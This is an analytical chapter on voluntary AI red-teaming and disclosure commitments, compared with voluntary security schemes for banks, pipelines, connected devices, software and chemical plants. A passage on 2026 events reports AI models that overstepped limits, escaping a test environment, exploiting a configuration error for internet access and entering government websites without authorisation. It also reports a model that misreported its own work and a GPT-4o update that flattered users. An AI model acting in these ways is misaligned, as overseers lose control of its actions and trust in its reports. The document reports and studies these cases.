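These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Inflection scored zero, and Amazon and Microsoft earned no point for external red-teaming, yet in November 2024 all three told Miller that they used both internal and external testers. They may have tested without publishing evidence, or overstated their testing to the reporter. IBM scored zero for red-teaming but earned a point elsewhere for reporting on adversarial testing, so the scores also depend on how the researchers defined their criteria. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight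 commitments required public reporting, and that a company that published nothing may still have kept its commitments.

A company's score can also make its testing look more thorough than it was, because the commitments never specified how much red-teaming was enough. A week of testing could earn the same point as six months. The study has no baseline from before the pledges, so it can't show whether signing them led anyone to test more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, but the Forum may have attracted companies that already did this work.

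Journalists found similar gaps by asking people directly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments named that danger. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, a possible precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that even when a company said it had red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders did not know what it had tested for or what it had found.

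### Testing in the first half of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more recent models, using evidence up to 3 June. Its panel graded nine developers on risk assessment, which includes their own tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders and rewards for people who report faults. A C means partial testing with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

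| Developer and model | Risk-assessment grade | Outside testers named before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | UK government institute |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
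| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | None commissioned, by its own account |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | None |

In a survey answered by five companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Both let testers use versions of the model without some of its safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what the model can do. Both made the final decision on which findings appeared in their own reports, and OpenAI required testers to get its approval before publishing pre-release results.

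Outside testing can also come late. OpenAI said that its external testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta's finished before that stage. A model that can break into computer systems could damage its developer's own network, so testing that is early enough to protect customers may still be too late for the developer. None of the nine companies reported hiring independent experts to check its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028, but those audits will check whether a company followed its safety framework.

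The index also contains some direct evidence that the range of testing has narrowed. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI has reported no randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5. None of the nine companies ran one for the model that the panel reviewed. Anthropic may have had a reasonable explanation, since Opus 4.7 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed, and nine biologists and two chemists still tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4.7. But uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's answers, which automated question sets measure poorly.

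Other tests in the same period clearly changed releases. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Before launch, Meta added protections that it judged sufficient to bring the risk down. Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and the company did not release a version to the public until June, when it released one with more safeguards.

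Between the winter 2025 index and this one, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, and OpenAI slipped slightly. These changes are a poor measure of testing because overall grades also reflect matters such as military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute also added two indicators this time, so some of the changes may come from the new method.

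The institute takes a side in this debate, concluding in its index that the credibility of AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Neither affects the risk-assessment grade, but the index is not a neutral audit. Mistral, which came last overall, did not return the survey, so its F for testing reflects an absence of public evidence. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

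### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, the company squeezed its internal safety tests into one week, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Transformer. One employee told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and said "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

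OpenAI's launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing fits the prediction that companies shorten tests when a rival is about to announce something, but one case is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing the date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

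Automation may well explain part of the cut. But METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, wrote that same month that it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 model. Automation is a less convincing answer to METR, because faster software inside OpenAI does not give outside researchers more days to follow up a strange result.

In survey answers from 2026, OpenAI reported giving outside testers up to three weeks of access to GPT-5.5. In 2025 some testers had described getting only a few days, so testing time may have stopped falling. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the newer one comes from the company and describes the tester who had access for longest. By 2026 OpenAI also had a legal duty to test in Europe. The reports from 2024 and early 2025 predate that duty, so they are some of the best evidence for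 the view that testing weakens without a mandate, although they concern only one company.

OpenAI also overruled its testers when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in a trial had liked it. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when its measurements of user satisfaction looked good.

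### Late and missing reports

Several developers released models in 2025 without the usual account of how they had tested them:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental and said it had already done safety tests, including adversarial ones.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its name for such a report, because it did not consider the model a frontier model.
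- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. A safety adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at launch.

A company that reports late may still have tested its model. Google and xAI both said they had tested, and GPT-4.1 may have posed little more danger than models OpenAI had already examined. But when a report comes three weeks after release, outsiders lose the chance to object while the company can still change its plans. Late reports also weaken the cooperation between rivals described earlier, which depends on each seeing what the other has tested.

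xAI was late with its safety framework too. In February 2025 it published a draft and promised a finished version within three months, but the final version appeared in August. By then the EU's duty to test had begun. Reports published since California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026 are no longer good evidence of what companies would publish voluntarily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

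From 2024 onwards, developers began to make the promises in their safety frameworks depend on what their competitors did.

Anthropic's October 2024 framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did lower them, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

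OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The same revision narrowed the framework's range of testing by removing persuasion from the dangers it tracks, because OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its terms of use and other policies.

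Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless every developer adopts them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. The Future of Life Institute believes the company has since effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original voluntary framework, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, and now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on where its competitors stand. Anthropic defended the change with the same argument about competition that is used to support a legal mandate. It said that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end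 up less safe.

One member of the institute's panel judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It is harder to show that the retreat reduced testing. After the change, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 for biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and deception, and the panel still gave its framework the highest grade of the nine. The new version also provides for outside reviews of some of the company's risk reports. Anthropic did give up a rule about how to respond to a bad test result. That rule protected the testers' power to change a release, which now depends more on what the company's leaders decide at the time.

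A weaker promise can occasionally improve the work. Anthropic's 2024 revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the company thought the shorter interval led to rushed tests. If testers used the extra time to try harder, they may have learned more from fewer rounds. The institute has a more basic objection to OpenAI's framework, which is that OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. Even a strict threshold therefore binds the company only as long as its leaders accept it.

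### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less consistently honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also reportedly more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and to use outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

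In the spring of 2025, OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' doubts, then promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. Eighteen months later, it held back a major model for that reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

The decision followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what people had asked. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in the week before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that used a configuration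 error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It resumed training about a month later, after tightening its security and barring internet access.

The August pause applied to training, and OpenAI kept releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after the pause became public. But the summer's incidents led it to test for more things. For that launch, it built a new test, based on one of the incidents, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Within a month, the company's next version had become worse at respecting such limits, so a good result for one model does not justify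 skipping the test on its successor.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that companies will hold back a product they could profitably sell. But holding it back cost OpenAI less than it may appear. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and that OpenAI had released two more models the week before, so customers already had plenty of recent OpenAI models to buy. On 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

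OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its framework, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the spring it had rated GPT-5.5 below Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough, so the rating alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules. Because both models received the same rating, it does suggest that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

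Customers would also have noticed the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product for a bank or a law firm, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back even without outside scrutiny. This supports the self-interest view for unreliable agents, but offers much less support for it on dangers such as biological weapons.

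Outside pressure was unusually strong that week. OpenAI announced its decision the day before its developer conference and the day before company executives met President Trump to sign the White House Accord. Senators were negotiating over a safety bill, and those talks stalled the morning after the announcement. A purely political motive seems unlikely, because the researchers' findings were specific and OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing failure just before two events at which it wanted to make a good impression. The timing could still have helped OpenAI present itself as a company that polices itself.

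OpenAI also faced legal pressure. The EU had been able to fine it since August, and Florida was already suing it. If the company had launched GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' objections, their warning could have been evidence against it in a later lawsuit. The decision shows that OpenAI's safety researchers could still stop a major release in September 2026. But because all these pressures favoured stopping it, we can't tell which of them a testing programme needs.

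### Testing by government institutes

Developers also give some models to government testers before release, though no law in the United States or Britain requires it. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US institute direct access to their models. Both governments later renamed their institutes, the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British one to the AI Security Institute.

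Voluntary testing has continued through a change of US president and the renaming of both government bodies. In 2026 the American centre tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, and the British institute tested its cyber abilities. OpenAI also gave the British testers prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how its monitoring systems work. Anthropic let the British institute study an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7, including the model's written reasoning. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a person more than ten hours, the model completed about five hours' worth of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again lists evaluations by the British institute, covering the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

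Other developers have participated less consistently. Google said in November 2025 that it had given the British institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute lists only private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have judged that an updated model needed less scrutiny, or it may have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute also lists no government testers for Meta's Muse Spark or xAI's Grok 4.1.

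OpenAI told the institute that neither government body had a financial tie to it or depended on it commercially, so unlike paid contractors, they don't risk losing a contract by reporting problems. The public may never see their full findings, because some government testers prefer to keep them private. Neither body can insist on more time, because the developer decides when a model is ready to share and when to launch it. The Senate bill that would have guaranteed the US government 45 days with each model failed in September.

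Government testing of AI models in the United States may not be entirely voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does the testing, is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department cited national security in an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, within days of the model's public release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. There is no sign that the department acted because either company had refused a test, and OpenAI at least was already working with its testers. But a developer that knows the department can take its model off the market has a good reason to give the department's testers early access to the next one.

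## What happened to earlier voluntary security schemes

In 2014 the Bank of England, which supervises British banks, invited the most important ones to let hired attackers try to break into their systems. No law required a bank to accept, but every bank needed its supervisor's goodwill in other matters, much as an AI developer now has reasons to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

Voluntary AI testing has a record of only about three years, and European law has covered part of that time. Some older industries have much longer records, so we can see what organisations did before and after a law took effect. Banks, pipeline operators, makers of connected devices and software companies took part in voluntary security schemes. American chemical plants went the other way, from a legal duty to none, when Congress let the duty lapse in July 2023.

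### Banks and their supervisors

In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, asked regulators to test how well the most important firms could withstand a cyberattack. The Bank first reviewed the tests that firms already ran. Its later briefing to an American regulator, CFTC's *Considering Bank of England's CBEST Program* (2015), says that these tests varied widely in scope, method and frequency, and did not show how a firm would cope with a likely attack. Banks had therefore been paying for security tests without being asked, but their supervisor could not tell from them whether the banks' defences were good enough.

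In response, the Bank launched CBEST in June 2014 (Bank of England, 2014). A specialist company first works out who might attack a particular bank and how, and penetration testers then imitate those attackers. The bank and its regulators agree the scope beforehand, concentrating on services whose failure could disrupt the economy. Afterwards they use the findings to agree a plan of repairs, which supervisors follow up. The whole process takes about six months, which gives testers ample time to work through a demanding range of targets.

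The Bank of England chose not to make CBEST compulsory because it thought compulsion would undermine its partnership with the firms. The law firm Orrick still expected significant take-up, as it wrote in *Bank of England Launches New Framework to Test for Cyber Vulnerabilities*. By July 2015 five firms had finished. Tech Monitor reported that ten had finished by the end of that year and another 25 had started. In June 2017 the total reached 31 of the 34 firms at the core of the financial system, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2017).

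Those 34 firms were under growing pressure. In July 2015 the Financial Policy Committee told regulators to work with them "to ensure that they complete CBEST tests", and most of the 31 finished after that. Some would have finished that late anyway, because the tests are slow and hiring testers can take a long time. In November 2016 thieves took £2.5 million from 9,000 Tesco Bank customers. Weeks later the Bank of England announced that CBEST would include regular spot checks by supervisors (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Beefs Up Cyber Resilience Tests for UK Banks* (2016)). The current guide, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, calls the tests "regulator-led". Regulators decide which firms to ask, and a firm may also volunteer.

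CBEST was voluntary in 2014 only in the sense that no statute required a test. A bank that refused one would have had to explain itself to its supervisor. The high participation is therefore good evidence of what a powerful supervisor can get by asking, but much weaker evidence that banks would have bought tests of this quality on their own. The Bank of England's review of their earlier testing suggests that many would not have.

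The European version was somewhat more separate from supervision. The European Central Bank published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The framework let authorities and firms decide whether and when to test (ECB, 2018), and firms did not pass or fail the tests. By April 2023, firms across the EU had undergone more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023).

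Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, offered the tests as a service. Its *TIBER-DE* states that participation is voluntary and that the scheme is not a supervisory instrument. *Simulating attacks to enhance security* (Burgau and Pausewang, 2024) reports that more than 20 German firms took part from 2020 onwards, some of them several times. Repeat tests are better evidence than first ones, because a firm that comes back already knows what the test costs and how embarrassing the findings can be. But the Bundesbank also helps to supervise banks, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty to test in September 2020, so German firms could anticipate the law almost from the start.

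That law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires selected firms to undergo a test of this kind at least every three years, though authorities can change the interval. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can stop a badly run test at one of the largest banks and order a repeat, or refuse to certify the test. A bank may still arrange a voluntary test, but it won't count towards the legal requirement.

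DORA's testing duty mostly binds firms that had already volunteered for tests. Burgau and Pausewang, who work for the German regulator BaFin, thought it highly unlikely that the duty would reach a firm that had never taken a voluntary test. The legislators also required the detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU, the voluntary scheme already in use. The main change for a German bank is that it can no longer refuse the next test.

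Like the Bank of England in 2014, Britain's AI Security Institute tests by invitation and brings expertise that companies may lack. However, it doesn't supervise AI developers and can't make them agree to a repair plan, so it can probably achieve less by asking than the banks' record suggests.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over security for American pipelines in 2001. It had the authority to make binding rules but relied on voluntary guidance for most of the next two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*.

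Jack Fox, who ran the pipeline programme until 2016, defended this approach for its speed. If the agency wanted companies to do something differently, he said, "we could have that change the next day with one phone call" (Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021), reprinting a Washington Post investigation). Defenders of voluntary AI testing similarly argue that regulators are slow.

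A voluntary scheme still needs staff to run it. Fox's staff peaked at 14 in 2012. A reorganisation in 2014 left only him, and the programme had recovered to just six people by 2020. He had tried to hire a couple of computer-security specialists in 2008 but never got them. According to Stars and Stripes, Fox told reporters that his team assumed companies were protecting themselves properly, but that the team lacked the expertise to be sure.

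The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the scheme in 2018. It found that for more than five years the TSA had not checked whether companies fixed the weaknesses its reviews had found. The guidelines also asked companies to decide which of their facilities were critical and needed extra protection. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems decided that they had none, according to JD Supra's *TSA's Pipeline of Cybersecurity*. The TSA clarified the meaning of "critical" in April 2021, about two and a half years after the GAO had asked it to.

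On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found that criminals had locked some of its business computers with ransomware, malicious software that blocks access until the victim pays. The company shut down its whole pipeline as a precaution, which caused petrol shortages across the south-eastern United States. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

Colonial had put off a voluntary federal review. The TSA began offering in-depth assessments of pipeline companies' computer security in December 2018, and Stars and Stripes reports that it discussed one with Colonial three times in the year or so around the attack. No assessment took place, and Colonial gave the pandemic and a move to a new headquarters as its reasons. In late March they had tentatively discussed a date in mid-May, which fell about a week after the attack.

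Colonial did spend money on security. A spokesman said the company had hired four independent firms over four years to assess its risks and had raised its IT spending by about half since 2017. It also took part in the TSA's annual interviews, according to E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked*. One consultant told the Post that such reviews were "pretty easy" to get through because the assessors accepted general answers.

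Colonial's chief executive later told the Senate that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. A competent tester might well have found the account, but nobody can show that the federal review would have, and four paid assessments evidently did not lead the company to close it. This suggests that a programme's budget is a weak guide to its effectiveness. Drivers and businesses across several states also bore costs that Colonial never paid, so the company's loss was smaller than society's.

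The government moved to mandatory rules within weeks. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), a testimony for the GAO, describes two directives. The first, in May, required certain operators to compare their security with the TSA's guidelines and report the gaps. The second, in July, required specific protections, a plan for responding to attacks and an annual review of the company's network design. An outside party had to do the review, according to the Federal Register. Operators that did not comply faced fines.

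| | Voluntary scheme | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| TSA pipeline staff | 14 in 2012, 1 in 2014, 6 in 2020 | 34, by the agency's count in May 2021 |
| In-depth computer-security reviews | None before December 2018; 23 in the first five months of 2021 | A design review every year for covered operators |
| Penalty for ignoring advice | None | Fines |

The agency had begun to strengthen the programme before the Colonial attack, so the attack doesn't explain every change in the table. The figures also measure activity and are only weak evidence of how secure the pipelines became.

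The TSA remained slow even after it made the rules binding. In 2022 it rewrote the July directive to set outcomes and give companies more choice in how to meet them (Federal Register), and it has renewed the directives since. But in 2024 the GAO reported that four of its six computer-security recommendations to the TSA were still open. The GAO had also found that the directives did not match leading practice on ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them (ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*).

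### Reporting flaws in connected devices

A vulnerability disclosure policy tells people where to report security weaknesses they find in a company's products, such as baby monitors or smart locks, and explains how the company will respond. It costs far less than a red team, so we might expect companies to adopt one readily if self-interest were enough.

Most makers of consumer devices have not adopted vulnerability disclosure policies. Since 2018 the British security company Copper Horse has checked for these policies on the websites of manufacturers whose products appear on large retailers' best-seller lists around the world. The IoT (internet of things) Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results, most recently in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

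| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect in April 2024. It requires makers of connected consumer products sold in Britain to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when they will respond. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The share of manufacturers with a policy for reporting flaws rose by almost 12 percentage points that year.

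The jump looks less impressive beside the longer trend. The 2023 figure fell because the researchers added many manufacturers to their list. If we skip that year, adoption rose by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. In 2022, two years before the law took effect, the researchers forecast that the 2025 figure would be just short of 40%, and it was 40.5%.

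The law may still have had some effect. The list is global, and many of the companies on it may not sell in Britain. The law may also have contributed to the earlier rise, because the British government published a code of practice for these devices in 2018 and soon began consulting on making parts of it compulsory. Companies may have adopted policies early because they expected a legal duty, as the theory of heading off legislation would predict.

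The quality of the policies changed faster than their number. Panesar and colleagues also count the manufacturers that have a policy and give some idea of how quickly they will respond, which is roughly what the British law requires. Their share of the list more than doubled in 2024, and their number grew from 97 to 136 the following year. Some of the new policies cite the Act by name.

Shops provide another check, since the Act also puts duties on retailers. In Britain, the share of popular manufacturers on sale with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. Currys, John Lewis and Argos reached 100%, while Amazon UK reached 60%. But the American share rose much more, from 45% to 77%, without a comparable federal duty. A manufacturer that writes a policy for British customers usually publishes it for everyone, so the law may have had effects abroad. The researchers had also capped their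 sample at 15 manufacturers per shop, which cut Walmart's number from 29 and probably left a larger proportion of famous brands.

Publishing a policy for reporting security flaws does not guarantee that a company reads the reports. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. On HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies, the exercise company Peloton answered only 11% of reports within the recommended time. Weber, which makes barbecues and seems to have adopted its policy because of the British law, answered 33% in time. Some new policies are in the legal pages of a website, where a researcher who has found a flaw is unlikely to look. A legal duty to publish a policy does little to prevent programmes like these, which exist mostly in name.

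Newcomers also lower the average. Of the 68 manufacturers that joined the list in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 183 (43%) of the 423 already on it. A voluntary custom among established companies doesn't automatically spread to new ones, and the law didn't yet cover most of the newcomers either.

However, one result suggests that companies can adopt security policies without a legal mandate. Panesar and colleagues also follow 48 companies that sell connected devices to businesses, and 44 of them (92%) have a policy. The British Act covers consumer products, so it can't be the main reason. Business customers can ask about security before they buy and choose another supplier if they aren't satisfied, which a shopper choosing a baby monitor rarely does. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves, but a gap between 92% and 41% is hard to attribute to chance.

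### A pledge by software companies

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked software companies to sign its Secure by Design pledge. The first 68 signatories included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025. They promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals for business software, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and a policy for reporting flaws.

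Nobody had to check whether signatories did what they had signed up to. Those that made progress were supposed to publish an account of it, while those that made none were only encouraged to tell CISA about their difficulties. The public record is therefore skewed towards successes.

Even real improvements may have had little to do with the pledge, because a company can promise what it has already decided to do. In 2024, Amazon Web Services began requiring a second check for its customers' most powerful accounts, which is the kind of change the pledge asked for. But it had announced that plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed. The White House commitments on AI have the same problem, since some signatories had red teams before they signed.

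The pledge has lost much of its support inside the government. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the work at CISA, left in April 2025. In January of that year, President Biden had ordered federal software suppliers to send CISA evidence of secure development, which it would check. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. The signatures remain, but the cancellation removed a purchasing rule that might have given signatories a reason to keep going.

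No disaster ended this scheme and no law replaced it, so it is the closest match to the voluntary AI commitments. It is also the least informative of the five, because there is no independent measure of what the signatories did before or after signing.

### Chemical plants after their mandate lapsed

In 2006, Congress made security a legal duty for American chemical plants because it feared terrorists might steal or release dangerous chemicals. The industry already had a voluntary security code under Responsible Care, but the GAO had reported in 2003 that nobody knew how well prepared the plants were.

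Under the new law, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, sites that held large enough amounts of certain chemicals had to report them to the government. The riskiest sites had to write and carry out a security plan. Federal inspectors visited, and the government could fine a site or order it to stop operating. In its last years the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites.

The legal authority for these rules expired on 28 July 2023, and the sites' legal duties became voluntary. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the authority, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent. He did the same in 2026 with the bill for an AI off-switch.

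The end of the mandate could have shown whether sites maintain their security voluntarily, but the inspectors who could have recorded the result lost their authority on the same day. CISA, which ran the programme, can no longer enter a site without permission or require it to report what it holds. It offers voluntary assessments through a service called ChemLock, but sites that have stopped maintaining their security are unlikely to request one.

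Most of the evidence comes from before the lapse. CISA said it had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and that more than a third found at least one security gap. If that rate continued, more than 50 sites a month would have gaps that no inspector now finds. This estimate of missed findings doesn't show that security has become worse. The inspection results do suggest that even sites under a legal duty let their security weaken between visits.

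Precautions bought once are more likely to last than those that cost money every year. A site that has built a fence and installed cameras has little reason to remove them, but a manager can save money by cutting guards, drills and staff time. Red-teaming is also a recurring cost. The government's checks of about 9,000 names a month against its list of suspected terrorists stopped at once, and sites couldn't continue them because companies can't search that list themselves.

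The industry's main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, campaigned for the law's return. Its members had already paid for their security plans, and a law would hold their less careful competitors to the same standard. The campaign also gave sites a reason to keep their measures in place, because removing them would be wasteful if Congress soon restored the duty. Even if sites kept their measures in the first months after a lapse, that would therefore be weak evidence that they would still have them ten years later.

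### How the five compare

| Scheme | Who checked | Who could punish | Did an incident lead to binding rules? | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank red-teaming | Accredited testers, with regulators watching | Supervisors, informally at first | No single incident | 31 of 34 core British firms tested in three years |
| Pipelines | A small federal team | Nobody, until 2021 | Yes, Colonial | 34 of the top 100 systems named no critical facility |
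| Connected devices | Anyone who visited the website | Nobody, until Britain's 2024 law | No single incident | 24% had a policy in 2023 and 41% in 2025 |
| Software pledge | The signatories themselves | Nobody | No binding rules followed | More than 250 signatures, no common measure of progress |
| Chemical plants | Federal inspectors, until July 2023 | The government, until July 2023 | Yes, the attacks of September 2001 | Gaps in over a third of inspections under the law |

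Participation was highest when the organisation asking companies to take part also had power over them. The pipeline case shows that companies must also believe the organisation will use that power. The TSA could have issued binding rules at any time after 2001, just as the Bank of England could have pressed its banks harder in 2014. But after years of guidelines without penalties, a pipeline company had little reason to fear consequences for postponing a review.

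This fits the view that outside pressure decides, but the organisations' own potential losses could also explain it. Banks may have tested more because a break-in loses them money and their customers' trust, while the maker of a hijacked camera may never hear about it. Both explanations also fit the business-device makers, whose customers are better at asking questions and more expensive to lose. The five schemes differ in too many ways to separate the two explanations.

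Unlike the other voluntary schemes, the banks' scheme, CBEST, also gave outsiders a close view of the work. Regulators agreed the scope, saw the findings and followed the repairs. Copper Horse can see whether a device maker has a policy, but only occasionally whether anyone answers the reports. Most of the evidence on AI companies is similarly about whether policies exist rather than how they are carried out.

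A voluntary scheme can become law because it failed or because it worked well enough for legislators to copy. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US turned two decades of voluntary guidance into binding rules within weeks. But the EU wrote DORA after several years of apparently successful testing, and Britain regulated connected devices after a long consultation, so incidents were not always the main cause.

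A list of this kind may also overstate how often voluntary schemes fail, because auditors and journalists investigate schemes that go wrong, and legislators are more likely to replace them. Suppose 100 industries start voluntary schemes, of which 60 work and 40 fail, and legislators later replace 20 of the failures and three of the successes with laws. Someone who studies only those 23 schemes will find that 87% of them had failed, compared with 40% of all 100.

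The bias can also make voluntary schemes look better than they were. A scheme that decays without a disaster attracts little attention too, and it may be remembered as a success if nobody measured what its members did. The software pledge could be remembered that way whatever its signatories achieved.

The device survey is less exposed to this problem than the other records. Its researchers choose manufacturers from best-seller lists before they know which have a policy, and they count those that do nothing as well as those that publicise their efforts. A comparable survey of AI would start with a list of widely used models and products, including those from companies that never promised any testing. Each year it would record how long testers had and what companies changed because of their findings.

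## What studies of safety and pollution pledges found

A survey like the one of device makers can show how many companies take a precaution, but not whether a pledge led them to take it. For that, researchers need to know what the companies that signed would have done without the pledge. The security schemes offer little evidence of this kind. Almost all of the core British banks took the tests, which left few untested banks for comparison. When the chemical plants' security mandate lapsed, the inspections that could have measured the effect stopped too.

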